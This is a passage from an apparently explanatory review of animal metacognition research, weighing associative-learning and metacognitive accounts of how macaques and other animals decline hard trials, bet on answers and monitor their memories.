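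Jozefowiez and colleagues also consider a task that the monkey has never practised. They assume that its tendency to give either answer starts out weaker than its tendency to decline. This can explain why a monkey declines a lot at first, but not why it would decline hard trials and accept easy ones, since it has no reward history that could make it treat them differently. Selective declining on the first few trials of a new task would therefore be much better evidence of metacognition than transfer after practice. Jozefowiez and colleagues concede that their model would struggle if monkeys transferred confidence judgements from a perceptual task to a memory task, as Kornell's monkeys did. They add that this would count only against their model, because somebody could still devise another one without metacognition.

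### Two models and one curve

The worked example above was designed to make the two models agree. To see how closely the models agree on real data, Smith and colleagues fitted both to Murph's 3,000 trials. Their response-strength model ties strength to how often each response has led to errors, rather than to distance from the end of the scale, but it has the same shape. It has two adjustable numbers, one for how steeply the strengths fall (best value 0.101) and one for the value of declining (0.108). The other model's two adjustable numbers are its criteria, which fit best at levels 27.1 and 34.2.

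Each model had to reproduce 180 proportions, one for each of the three responses at each of the 60 levels. The sum of the squared differences between the observed and predicted proportions was .2019 for the response-strength model and .126 for the two-criterion model. On average, the first model's predictions were off by about 1.9 percentage points and the second's by about 1.4.

The two-criterion model fits somewhat better, but Smith and colleagues don't claim that this settles the question in favor of metacognition. They fitted the two-criterion model to the response-strength model's predictions for Murph, as if those were a monkey's data, and the summed error fell to .0011. They also simulated 17 performers that used two criteria. The first had both criteria at level 30, and each later performer had them one level further out on each side, ending at 14 and 46. The first performer never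 declines, and the last declines over more than half the scale. When they fitted the response-strength model to each performer, the value of declining rose with the distance between the criteria. An S-shaped curve relating the two explained 99.93% of the variation.

They conclude that the two models are mathematically the same and differ only in what they call their parts. This is nearly right. All 17 performers had criteria equally far from level 30, so they differed only in the width of the band between the criteria. A response-strength model whose two curves are mirror images couldn't fit an animal with criteria at, say, 20 and 33, unless the modeller added a bias towards one answer. But a lopsided band is no better evidence of metacognition than a symmetrical one, so the other model's extra flexibility doesn't help us decide what the animal is doing.

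A good fit therefore can't show which process produced the behaviour. An associative model would fit if the monkey had learned by association, but it could also fit if the monkey had used another process. Smith and colleagues list several others that could have produced Murph's graph, including risk aversion and memorising individual boxes. They also complain that other researchers treat a good fit as proof of the process only when the model is associative. Reviewers have recommended rejecting papers because an associative model fitted the data, whereas a metacognitive model that fits persuades nobody.

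The names of the two models are also misleading. The "metacognitive" model compares perceived density with two fixed numbers, which is a first-order process, and nothing in it represents confidence. The "associative" model doesn't learn, since its strengths stay fixed throughout the simulated session. Le Pelley's simulations update the strengths after every trial, so they also predict how behaviour changes with experience.

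Smith and colleagues seem to go too far in wanting to exclude these models from the debate entirely, as their own counterexample shows. One theory of categorisation holds that animals store every example of a category separately and compare new items with all of them. A perfectly typical item can't be close to all the stored examples at once, so the theory predicts that an animal will sometimes reject it. A macaque accepted typical items at the highest possible rate, and the model was wrong by about 10 percentage points for each type of item. That model was useful because its predictions could be proved wrong, and the two models of declining could be useful too, in an experiment where they predict different things.

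Models of human confidence are also hard to tell apart. *Toward ‘Computational-Rationality’ Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* compared several models of how people judge their own perceptual decisions, and only one did measurably worse than the rest. Earlier, more comprehensive comparisons had contradicted each other, which the article attributes to how heavily such comparisons depend on the conditions that experimenters choose to test.

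### Does the simpler explanation win by default?

If the data fit both explanations equally well, critics would favor learning. Jozefowiez and colleagues write that Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that animals lack metacognition. Their more fundamental objection is that metacognition isn't an explanation, because its defenders name an ability without proposing a process for it. They want a computational model that includes metacognition and accounts for the data better than models without it. By that standard, the two-criterion model's smaller error on Murph's data should count as some evidence for metacognition, but almost nobody thinks it does, because calling a pair of criteria "metacognitive" doesn't add a process either.

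Crystal and Foote use Morgan's canon as a tie-breaker in this way. But if learning could explain five tasks and two new tasks turned out to require metacognition, they would reinterpret all seven as metacognition, because one explanation would then be simpler than two.

Smith and colleagues still deny that learning is the simpler explanation. They argue that critics switched to another associative account whenever experiments undermined one, and have invoked aversion to certain stimuli, reward history, reward maximisation, response speed and the animal's own hesitation. A single uncertainty monitor, they say, would cover perception, memory and timing. They also think it is unparsimonious to explain nearly identical data by metacognition in people and by conditioning in monkeys. They had already argued in 2009 that associative mechanisms explain some of the field's important results poorly.

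The point about generality is good, and it depends on evidence from many tasks, which Murph's curve can't provide. But a general uncertainty monitor would rule out only accounts based on particular stimuli, since an animal could use one signal in every task without representing itself as unsure. The comparison with people is weaker because one could equally conclude that people decline hard trials the way monkeys do, a possibility that Jozefowiez and colleagues raise.

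Murph's experiment included another manipulation that the fits leave out. On some trials, the monkeys had to do a second task at the same time, which occupied their working memory. Smith's team expected this to disrupt declining but not the "sparse" and "dense" answers, which they thought would be fairly automatic reactions to the box. As predicted, the second task disrupted declining far more than it disrupted the two answers.

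In the response-strength model, all three responses work the same way, so the model doesn't readily explain this result. The result counts against the view that declining is merely a third habit, and it suggests that the monkeys needed working memory or attention to decline well. It doesn't show that they used these to think about their own uncertainty, and Smith and colleagues say explicitly that what it shows falls far short of the full human ability. A 2024 review by Subias and colleagues still lists learned cue associations among the possible drawbacks of the opt-out design.

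### Would evolution favour self-monitoring?

Smith and colleagues think it plausible that evolution has given several species a way of managing uncertainty. If they are right, that might be a reason to prefer the metacognitive explanation. Watson built an evolutionary model of the opt-out paradigm to find out when such an ability would be beneficial.

Each simulated animal makes 100 decisions in its life. Declining always earns one point, a successful attempt earns a larger reward *R*, and a failed attempt earns nothing. The animal's true chance of success, *P*, varies from one decision to the next. The animal estimates *P* with some error, adds an inborn bias for or against trying, and makes the attempt if the result multiplied by *R* exceeds 1. Both the bias and metacognition (*M*) evolve. Metacognition ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values make the estimate more accurate. Because brain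 tissue needs energy, full metacognition subtracts between 5 and 20 points from the animal's lifetime score. Animals that score higher have more offspring, and small mutations alter both traits in each generation.

If success earns two points, declining earns one, and every value of *P* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an animal that always tries will average 100 points in its life, as will one that always declines. An animal that knows *P* exactly and tries only when *P* is above one half will average 125. Metacognition is then worthwhile if it uses up few points, but if it uses up 20, the net gain is only five. If *P* instead stays close to one half, as it does at the lowest variability Watson tested, perfect knowledge gains only about 9 points, and metacognition will often use up more than that.

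Watson's simulations are consistent with this arithmetic. Metacognition evolved when the chance of success varied a lot, and most strongly when the task was hard on average (a 25% success rate) but highly rewarding (three or four points). There, it let animals spot the rare occasions when a large reward was easy to get. When difficulty was consistent, the animals instead evolved a bias toward either trying everything or declining everything.

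When tasks were easy and well rewarded, animals with a strong bias and no metacognition did about as well as animals with strong metacognition and less bias. Watson suggests that this could describe capuchins, which do poorly on opt-out tests compared with other primates but show some metacognition in other tests. The idea is speculative, but if it is right, a species' reluctance to decline trials can reflect the food it evolved to find as much as a lack of metacognitive ability.

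The model can't show what the ability is, though. Watson assumes that the opt-out test can be a valid measure of metacognition. Even a simulated animal with *M* = 0 gets an estimate centred on its true chance of success, so the model already includes the signal that the rest of the field is arguing about. Watson says that animals that estimated the reward instead would probably evolve in the same way. Two animals that make the same choices and use the same energy will leave the same number of offspring on average, even if one is judging itself and the other only the food.

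## Do monkeys still decline hard trials without immediate feedback?

The learning explanation only works if the monkey can tell which of its answers went badly. Murph could, because food or a time-out immediately followed each answer. Under *deferred feedback*, the monkey completes a block of several trials before getting all the rewards and penalties. It knows roughly how well the block went but not which answers caused the time-outs.

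Suppose a monkey answers every trial, with equal numbers of easy and hard boxes, and is right on 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. With immediate feedback, its answers earn food at those same rates. If feedback instead comes after every 20 trials, and the monkey credits each answer with the average result of its block, answers to hard boxes get an average credit of 0.71 and answers to easy boxes 0.74. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to about two, so the monkey has little basis for learning to avoid hard boxes.

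Deferring feedback weakens the link between a trial and its outcome but doesn't eliminate it. In blocks of four, the same monkey would credit hard boxes with 0.67 and easy ones with 0.78, and a patient learner could still use that difference. The experimenters also shuffled the results, because a monkey with a good memory could have matched them to the trials if the computer had replayed them in order.

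### One monkey of two

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues gave this kind of task to people and two macaques. The monkeys classified boxes of dots as sparse or dense and could decline a trial. At the end of each block, they got all the food for their correct answers and then served all the time-outs for their errors. In almost any block, food therefore came soon after the last answer, whether or not that answer was right.

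The people declined adaptively, and so did one of the two monkeys. Smith and colleagues later reported that this monkey continued to do so on new tasks with different ranges of density. Bad memories of particular boxes from the old range would not have helped him identify the hard boxes in the new one. He saw the difficult boxes in the new ranges only under deferred feedback, though he got a short period of immediate feedback on the easiest boxes at both ends of each new range.

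The most informative result is that the monkey declined two density levels, bins 6 and 13, equally often, even though when he chose to answer he was right 95% of the time on bin 6 and only 24% on bin 13. An animal that had learned at which densities its answers led to time-outs should have declined bin 13 far more often. Across all the bins, how often he declined had essentially no relationship to how often his answers earned food.

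A score of 24% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing. On bin 13 the monkey was regularly giving the wrong answer more than wavering between the two, presumably because he had put the line between sparse and dense in the wrong place. This suggests that deferring feedback worked, since a monkey that could trace his time-outs to bin 13 would have changed his answer. Smith and colleagues conclude that his pattern of declining trials followed where he himself had divided the scale.

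That is a problem for the learning account, but it also limits the metacognitive account. A monkey who accurately sensed his own chance of being right would also have declined bin 13 more. The actual monkey probably relied on something like how close a box looked to his own dividing line. That closeness is a relation between the box and the line, and a monkey could respond to it without representing his own doubt.

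One success in two animals shows that a macaque can do this, and says very little about how many macaques can.

### Changing the task as well

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, gave people and monkeys a series of uncertainty tasks that differed in kind, not just in range, so few cues from one task could help with the next. As before, participants got rearranged feedback for the whole block after finishing it. Both species still declined the most difficult trials.

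In the 2006 experiment, a monkey that moved from one range of densities to another might have carried over a rule about how dots look, such as avoiding boxes that are neither crowded nor empty. Changing the task prevents this because the rule wouldn't apply. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the monkeys' responses could reflect a higher-level process that monitors decisions but need not involve full self-awareness.

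A related experiment from the same laboratory mixed several discrimination tasks, so the monkeys had to switch between them. Four of five macaques declined trials adaptively. An animal that relied on a separate learned cue for each task would have had to keep track of several sets of cues at once, which is possible but seems laborious.

### Le Pelley's reply

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, argued in response that a simple reinforcement learning model could account for the key findings of Couchman's experiment, along with several others that researchers had cited as evidence against associative learning. He disputed the inference that an associative learner could not have produced the pattern without immediate feedback on hard trials, not the finding that the monkeys declined those trials.

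Smith, Jackson and Church (2019) oppose models of this kind. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, they describe such models as rows of registers, one for each perceived level of the stimulus. The registers hold response strengths like those in the model of Murph's curve, but the outcome of each trial changes these strengths.

The model doesn't need the middle registers to collect errors, which they can't do if the feedback on hard trials gives it no information. The participants had difficult trials only under deferred feedback, and the 2006 monkey had immediate feedback on the easy ends of the scale. An animal that has learned to answer "sparse" to very sparse boxes will also tend to answer "sparse" to fairly similar boxes, and this tendency, which psychologists call *generalisation*, weakens as the boxes become less similar. Boxes in the middle resemble neither end closely, so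 both answers are weak there even if the animal has never made an error on them.

A hypothetical example shows that this is enough. Suppose a monkey gets immediate feedback only on levels 1 to 10 and 51 to 60 of a 60-level scale. Within those ranges, the correct answer has a strength of 1. Outside them, its strength is exp(−0.05*d*), where *d* is the distance in levels from the nearest trained box of the same kind. Declining has a constant strength of 0.45, and the monkey makes the strongest response.

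| Level of the box | Strength of "sparse" | Strength of "dense" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | Sparse |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.21 | Sparse |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.27 | Sparse |
| 28 | 0.41 | 0.32 | Decline |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Decline |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.58 | Dense |

This monkey declines every box from level 26 to level 35, although it has learned nothing from any box between levels 11 and 50. Deferring feedback on the hard trials doesn't change its behavior, because it never needed that feedback.

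The same reasoning weakens the evidence from bins 6 and 13. Smith and colleagues call the result with these bins contrary to all associative interpretations, because such interpretations predict that monkeys will decline most where their answers have been least successful. That prediction holds if errors on hard boxes drive declining. If declining instead comes from generalisation, the record on hard boxes plays no part, so a monkey could easily decline two bins equally often despite very different success on them.

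The weak point is the strength of 0.45 given to declining. If it were below about 0.37, this monkey would never decline, and if it were above 1, the monkey would decline every trial. Something must have set the strength between these limits before the hard trials began. A monkey could have learned this value in earlier tasks and carried it over, as Crystal and Foote's flat value allows, so its whole training history matters. An experiment that defers feedback only in the final task can't show how the monkey came to value declining.

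A good fit shows only that learning could have produced the behaviour, but this was enough for Le Pelley's purpose, because Couchman's group had argued that learning could not have produced it.

### The exchange of 2014

Smith, Couchman and Beran returned to the dispute in *Animal Metacognition: A Tale of Two Comparative Psychologies* (2014), and wrote in its abstract that the associative descriptions had "failed". According to Basile and Hampton's *Metacognition as Discrimination* (2014), two of the article's reasons are that associative accounts do not describe performance in all the experimental designs and do not explain why species differ.

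Pigeons and capuchins learn well from reward and punishment, so if declining is ordinary learning, it is odd that they decline hard trials much less readily than rhesus macaques. Hampton (2019) also finds the contrast between capuchins and rhesus monkeys striking, but says the reason is unclear. A learning theorist could say that time-outs bother some species more than others, which would change how much they gain by declining. Capuchins did decline more when experimenters raised the risk of error. But without independent evidence of how much time-outs bother each species, this explanation could be adjusted to fit any result.

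According to Smith, Jackson and Church, Le Pelley's *Primate Polemic* continued to criticise the attribution of metacognition to animals and to explain their performance by associative learning. They answer that the models would fit an obviously conscious human just as well, so using them would mean classifying even the clearest instance of metacognition as associative. This extends their earlier point about good fits, but it gives no reason to think that Le Pelley's model is wrong about the monkeys.

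They also argue that at the threshold, where a stimulus is truly ambiguous, the two answers are equally strong, so the stimulus can't control either of them, and a tie can't drive the animal to a third response that earns nothing. In the example above, though, the monkey declines at level 30 because both answers are weak, not because they are tied. If they were tied at 0.8, it would pick one of them. The argument does succeed against a cruder account, in which a box at the threshold is itself a signal that the animal has learned to answer with the decline button.

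Basile and Hampton agreed with much of the criticism of the models but doubted that Smith's alternative would help specify the mechanisms. They suggested treating metacognition as a discrimination problem. A researcher would list the signals that might control the decline response and vary them separately, as psychophysicists do to find out which features of a sound or pattern an animal is using. This approach is useful because researchers don't first have to agree on whether to call the signal that controls the response "metacognitive".

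### Occupying the monkey's working memory

Another way to compare responses is to interfere with them. Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2013) did this with four macaques in *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques*. A second task that occupied Murph's working memory disrupted declining far more than it disrupted the answers "sparse" and "dense".

That comparison has a flaw, since the decline response belongs to the hardest part of the scale and the other two mostly to the easy parts. The experiment therefore also tested a "middle" response, which replaced the decline option and earned food when the box was of middling density. This response covers the same boxes as declining and needs the same two cut-offs. If declining were simply the monkey's way of labelling middling boxes, as the Putanumonit blogger suspected of the rats, the load should have hurt both responses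 equally, but it hurt the "middle" response much less.

Smith and colleagues cite a similar result in people. In an experiment by Schwartz, a memory load sharply reduced how often volunteers reported that a word was on the tip of their tongue. Schwartz concluded that working memory and the monitoring of memory share processes.

The "middle" result suggests that declining isn't just a third category label. It's less clear what the load's selective effect on declining supports, because the mental rehearsal that Carruthers proposes would itself need working memory. The load would therefore disrupt declining even in a monkey that never represented itself as unsure. The experimenters say the result is consistent with the decline response being an elementary index of metacognition.

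Reward is another possible reason for the difference. The "middle" response earned food and the decline response did not, so a monkey under load may have stopped using the button that earned less food. Some evidence from capuchins suggests that reward isn't the full explanation. In *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009) found that capuchins used a rewarded "middle" response but hardly ever declined, then repeated the comparison with the overall pace and reward structure of the two tasks made equal. Five of the six capuchins behaved as before, and the sixth also used the decline response appropriately. Lack of incentive therefore explains the capuchins' reluctance less well than it first seemed to. Incentive may still have affected how the macaques responded to load, but the capuchin result makes it harder to treat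 the decline and "middle" responses as the same response with different rewards.

### A monkey that rewarded itself

All these arguments assume that the experimenter controls the rewards. Sayers, Evans and colleagues (2015) question that assumption in *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey*. They point out that critics who explain uncertainty responses by reinforcement always take reinforcement to mean receiving and eating earned food, and that surprisingly few researchers have recorded what animals do from trial to trial. The monkey they describe sometimes rewarded itself with food instead of letting the computer time its rewards.

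If a monkey eats when it likes, it partly defers its own feedback, and a model that adds a unit of value after each correct answer no longer describes what it experiences. A learning theorist can reply fairly easily that the sight or sound of an arriving pellet can become rewarding in itself, as a clicker does for a dog, and that it still comes right after a correct answer. The monkey also can't delay time-outs, which the computer imposes. The observations come from a single animal, and they are better evidence against careless use of the word "reinforcement" than against explanations based on learning.

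### What a learning account now needs

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain these animals' behavior. The evidence justifies this conclusion for one version of the learning account. Deferred feedback makes it very unlikely that the successful monkeys declined hard boxes because errors on those same boxes had made them unpleasant. The changes of task make it equally unlikely that they were avoiding a remembered set of bad stimuli.

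Le Pelley's reply shows that a more flexible first-order account remains viable. This account assumes that the animal learns answers on easy trials and generalises them to harder ones, and that the value of declining carries over between tasks. To explain the load experiment, it also needs a reason why choosing to decline takes more working memory than choosing an answer, which the basic model does not provide. The resulting account differs considerably from a conditioned avoidance reaction, but it still doesn't assume that the animal represents its own mind.

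One could test the generalisation part by reversing the usual training. The invented monkey would get immediate feedback only on levels 20 and 41, and then see the whole scale with feedback deferred. At level 30, ten steps from a trained box, "sparse" now has a strength of 0.61, which is higher than the strength of declining. At level 1, nineteen steps away, its strength is only 0.39, which is lower. The simple model therefore predicts that the monkey will answer the boxes hardest to classify and decline the most obvious ones. A monkey that declines boxes near its own dividing line will do the opposite.

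Even prompt answers at levels 1 and 60 would rule out only the simpler learning model. Animals trained to tell two stimuli apart often respond most strongly to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the other, an effect known as *peak shift*. A learning model that includes peak shift could also predict those prompt answers.

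## Do monkeys and rats know when they remember?

In Murph's task, the density of the box showed how hard the trial was, so a learned rule about boxes could explain his behaviour. Memory tests remove most of that cue, because their difficulty depends on what the animal has retained. A monkey may easily recognise a photograph on one trial and fail to recognise the same photograph on another because it was scratching itself when the photograph appeared. If it takes the test when it would pass and declines when it would fail, it can't be following a rule about the photograph.

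In 1998, Smith, Shields and Washburn tested the memory of two macaques, Abel and Baker. The monkeys saw four polygons one after another, drawn at random from a set of 101, and then a single polygon. They could report whether it had been in the list or decline to answer. Monkeys, like people, remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and these two declined more often when the polygon came from the middle. They could not have worked out a polygon's place in the list from its appearance.

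In his 2009 review, Hampton notes that both monkeys declined most often when the polygon had not been in the list at all. That made sense for Abel, who did rather badly on those trials, but Baker did well on them and declined anyway. Hampton suggests looking at how long each monkey took to answer. If Baker was slow but usually right on these trials, he may have learned to decline whenever he hesitated, which would help on most trials but not on these. The decline option was also on the screen with the two answers, so response competition could have produced the same results.

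### Hampton's two macaques

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, dealt with both problems by making two male macaques decide before they could see the test. Each trial had four steps:

1. A picture, called the sample, appeared on the screen.
2. The sample disappeared and the monkey waited. Hampton had lengthened this delay until the monkeys scored somewhere between chance and perfection.
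3. The monkey chose between an option to take the test and an option to decline it. On a third of trials only the first option appeared, so the monkey had to take the test.
4. If the monkey took the test, it had to pick the sample out from among other pictures. A correct choice earned a favourite food. If the monkey declined, it got a less attractive food for certain.

Suppose the test shows four pictures and the monkey values the sure food half as much as its favourite. A monkey that has forgotten the sample has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly, so it should decline the test.

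Tests are harder after a long wait, so a monkey could use the length of the wait to decide whether to take a test, without consulting its memory. Jozefowiez and colleagues used this cue to make their learning model fit Hampton's data. But a monkey that relied only on the wait would do no better on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a long wait a monkey remembers the sample on 40% of trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. On forced tests it scores 55% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25). If it declines only trials on which it has forgotten, and declines half of those, it scores about 68% on the tests it takes. If it declines at random, or because the wait was long, it still scores 55%.

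According to Crystal (2019), Hampton's method came to be considered the field's gold standard. Crystal illustrates it with data from one monkey, which declined the test more often after long waits. The monkey was also more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it was forced to take, and this advantage grew as the test got harder. A monkey relying only on how long it had waited would also have declined more often after long waits, but it would not have been more accurate on chosen tests at each wait.

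Hampton also included some trials with no sample, so the monkey had nothing to remember. The wait and the choice were as usual, and the monkey overwhelmingly declined the test. A monkey that chose by the length of the delay would have declined these trials no more often than others with the same delay. Hampton also used new pictures every day, so the monkeys couldn't have been relying on a record of which pictures they had done badly on.

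Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness across multiple generalization tests*, largely answered the objection that a cautious animal might take the safe food whenever something strange happens, such as a trial without a sample. Six monkeys had to remember which of four places held the food. Two changes made the location harder to remember, and one made it easier in a way the monkeys had not met before. The monkeys appropriately adjusted how often they declined the test in all three cases. If they had declined because a trial was unusual, they should have declined more after the helpful change too.

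Hampton's 2001 experiment had only two subjects. Shea and Heyes, in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, cautiously describe its result as suggesting that at least one macaque can use its memory to predict whether it will succeed. The later study used six monkeys, which makes it less likely that Hampton had found one unusual animal.

### Public and private cues

Hampton's 2009 review organises the field around whether an onlooker could have made the judgement equally well. His example is a psychologist. A colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, and she has to try to recall it to answer. A friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. She says yes, but the friend could have judged that equally well from her job and the child's age. Hampton calls the evidence behind the first answer *private* and the evidence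 behind the second *public*.

He then sorts the possible causes of declining into four classes. *Environmental cues* are features of the animal's surroundings that correlate with difficulty, such as the density of a box, the similarity of two pictures or the length of a wait. An itch or a sudden noise can also be a cue if it tends to spoil performance. *Behavioural cues* come from the animal's own conduct, such as answering slowly or looking back and forth between the options. *Response competition*, the third class, needs no cue. *Introspection* is the private class, in which the animal responds to its own uncertainty or to the weakness of its memory.

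Each of the three public classes has its own experimental control. New stimuli test for environmental cues. Asking the animal before it sees the test removes most behavioural cues, because it has nothing yet to hesitate over. Separating the decline option from the answers in time removes response competition. Hampton went through the main experiments and judged which explanations each one left standing:

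| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones, 1995 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Macaques and dots, 1997 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Macaques and lists of polygons, 1998 | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Hampton's macaques, 2001 | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Apes or macaques looking into tubes, 2001 and 2004 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
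| Rats and noises, 2007 | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Macaques betting on answers, 2007 | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

Hampton considered introspection a possible explanation for every experiment in his table. His own experiment comes out best, though he had designed it around the controls he used to judge it. He still attributes its results to introspection only tentatively, because he does so by ruling out alternatives and doesn't think his list of them is complete.

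He describes one alternative explanation himself. A monkey may be alert on some trials and inattentive on others, and may be able to tell which from its posture or general arousal. If it learned to take tests when alert and decline them when not, it would do better on the tests it took. The trials with no sample count against this explanation, because an alert monkey should have accepted the test on those trials too. The explanation works only if the sample itself triggers the alert state.

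Elimination also doesn't settle what the private signal is, which matters more for the wider dispute. Hampton suggests three possibilities. A monkey in his task might have only an indicator that some memory is present, without access to its content. It might call up an image of the sample and judge by how vivid it is. Or it might recall the occasion on which it saw the sample. In all three cases, the monkey should decline the test when there was no sample, and the experiment can't separate them.

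### Seven explanations for a second look

The tube task in Hampton's table tests whether an animal looks for information it lacks. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can then reach for a tube immediately or first bend down and look through the tubes. Chimpanzees, orangutans, macaques and children all bend down more often when they haven't seen where the food went.

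A monkey could do this without consulting its memory. In 2015, Benjamin Basile, Hampton and colleagues tested the idea that monkeys monitor their memory against six rival explanations. In terms of the tubes, the rivals are roughly these:

- **Behavioural cue association:** the monkey has learned to look when it finds itself hesitating.
- **Rote response learning:** it has learned a fixed response to each kind of trial, such as looking whenever there was a screen.
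- **Expectancy violation:** a trial on which nobody visibly hid any food surprises the monkey, and it investigates.
- **Response competition:** a monkey that saw the food reaches for it at once, and one that didn't has no such urge to crowd out looking.
- **Generalised search:** it simply looks around until it sees food.
- **Postural mediation:** it keeps its body turned towards the right tube, so that its posture does the remembering.

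Postural mediation is an old worry in this kind of research. In early memory experiments by Walter Hunter, animals in a start box saw a light go on and off above one of several doors and later had to approach that door. Some did so by staying pointed at the door throughout the delay.

Basile's team moved the task to a computer. A monkey could take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. The monkeys chose to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether it had lapsed on its own or the experimenters had weakened it. The team repeatedly found support for memory monitoring and none for the six rival explanations. They also found limited evidence that monkeys monitor how easily a memory comes to them.

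This is the most thorough challenge to the public explanations so far, and it concerns a behaviour other than declining. The team concluded that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a *discriminative cue*, the term in learning research for a signal, such as a light or a tone, that indicates which response will be rewarded. This conclusion is fairly modest because, although the signal is inside the monkey, the monkey could learn about it in the same way it would learn about a light.

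Under the response-competition explanation, a strong urge to reach for food suppresses looking, so apes should look less when the food is better. The psychologist Josep Call tested this, and his apes did more unnecessary looking for better food, according to Subias and colleagues, who add that apes may simply enjoy looking at a treat. Apes also cut back on looking when it took more effort, but mainly when they already knew where the food was. An animal that searched its surroundings until it happened to see food would cut back equally whether or not it already knew the location.

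### Betting on a remembered picture

Wagering gives the animal more to go on than a decision made before the test, because it has already answered. After Kornell, Son and Terrace's macaques had learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, the experimenters gave them a memory task. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, the monkey saw six pictures in turn, then nine together. It had to touch the one that had been among the six, and then it placed its bet.

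A monkey guessing among nine pictures should never make a high bet that wins or loses three tokens, because it would lose about 2.3 tokens on average (3 × 1/9 − 3 × 8/9). In the fox study's summary, a wrong high bet earns nothing instead of costing three tokens. Under that rule, a high bet would be worthwhile above a one-in-three chance of being right instead of two in three, so the penalty makes the game a much stricter test.

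The monkeys bet appropriately in the memory task straight away. A rule about line lengths or dot densities would not have helped there, and Jozefowiez and colleagues had conceded that their learning model would struggle with such a transfer. The monkeys also learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

Hampton's objection concerns the time the monkeys took to answer. Kornell's team reported that slow answers were more often wrong and were more often followed by low bets. A monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer could apply this rule in any task, on its first day. The transfer therefore shows that the cue is general but not that it is private, since an observer timing the answers could have made many of the same bets.

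Brown's 2015 thesis, *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, which Hampton supervised, came closer to ruling this out. Her monkeys carried their use of the decline option over from perceptual tests to memory tests, where the display gives no clue to difficulty. In her last experiment they had to choose whether to decline before the memory test appeared, and how often they declined still depended on how hard the test was going to be. They had not yet answered, so they could not have been judging the speed of their answers. Brown calls this provisional evidence that monkeys can use a private cue, such as uncertainty, across different kinds of task. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, describes such transfer as sometimes weak, which is a good reason not to treat it as evidence of a single all-purpose monitor.

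*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* points the same way, using waiting time as the monkeys' bets. Four macaques did both a memory task and a perceptual task over 20 days. The experimenters scored how well each monkey's waiting times separated its right answers from its wrong ones, adjusting for how good it was at the task. Without this adjustment, a monkey that finds a task easy could look insightful by always waiting. All four monkeys scored above zero in both tasks, where zero means no insight. This shows that the ability exists in both domains, but not that one process serves both.

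### The timing of the question

A drawback of Hampton's design is that the monkey must decide whether to take the test before seeing it, when it has little to go on except whether it has a memory at all. Once the pictures are on the screen, it can also use how alike they are and whether one of them looks familiar. According to Hampton, declining tests improves monkeys' accuracy more when they can see the test than when they have to decide in advance.

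A monkey can use *working memory*, keeping the sample actively in mind during the wait, or it can do nothing during the wait and rely on one picture then seeming familiar. An experimenter can make familiarity useless by showing the same few pictures all day, since every picture on the test then looks familiar.

*Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* tested six monkeys on both kinds of memory. In each session of 120 trials, half the choices to take or decline the test came during the delay, and half came when the test pictures were visible but dimmed, before the monkey could touch them. The experimenters adjusted the delay for each monkey to keep its accuracy on forced tests at an intermediate level. The monkeys' choices tracked their accuracy with both kinds of memory and at both times, most closely when the pictures were visible and the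 monkeys could use familiarity.

So performance was best in the condition where a first-order explanation is easiest. If one of several pictures looks familiar, the monkey can react to that picture. When it has to choose during the wait, it has no picture to react to, and it does worse but still clearly succeeds.

### Remembering the order of events

In the order-of-events task from the first section, the monkey could see the two test pictures when it chose whether to accept the test, but it could not tell from the pictures alone how difficult the test would be. Templer and colleagues wanted to know whether monkeys can monitor a relation between two memories, not only the presence of a memory.

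They looked for public cues in two places. One was the time a monkey took to choose. The six monkeys were slower to decline than to accept, averaging 1,565 milliseconds against 1,367. But how often they declined changed reliably with the distance between the pictures, and how long they took did not, so the team concludes that slowness can't have been the cue. They think the monkeys were slower to decline because finding nothing in memory takes longer than finding something.

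The team also checked whether the monkeys declined simply because their memories of both pictures were weak, which would be ordinary memory monitoring and not monitoring of order. They compared pairs from early in the list with pairs from late in the list, at the same distance apart, and found no reliable difference in how often the monkeys declined. With six monkeys, this is not very strong evidence of no difference. For pairs with two other pictures between them, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off.

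Templer's team had shown in an earlier study that monkeys don't solve the task by choosing the picture they remember less well. When one of the two test pictures was new, and so should have had no memory strength, the monkeys still chose the one from the list.

A first-order explanation is still possible, as it was for the macaques that compared two patches of dots. If the monkey has some impression of how long ago it saw each picture, the choice is hard when the two impressions are similar, and the monkey could be responding to that similarity. In Hampton's terms the similarity is private, because nobody watching the screen could see it. Whether it is about the monkey's mind or about when the pictures appeared is a separate question.

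### A clear picture and an unearned bet

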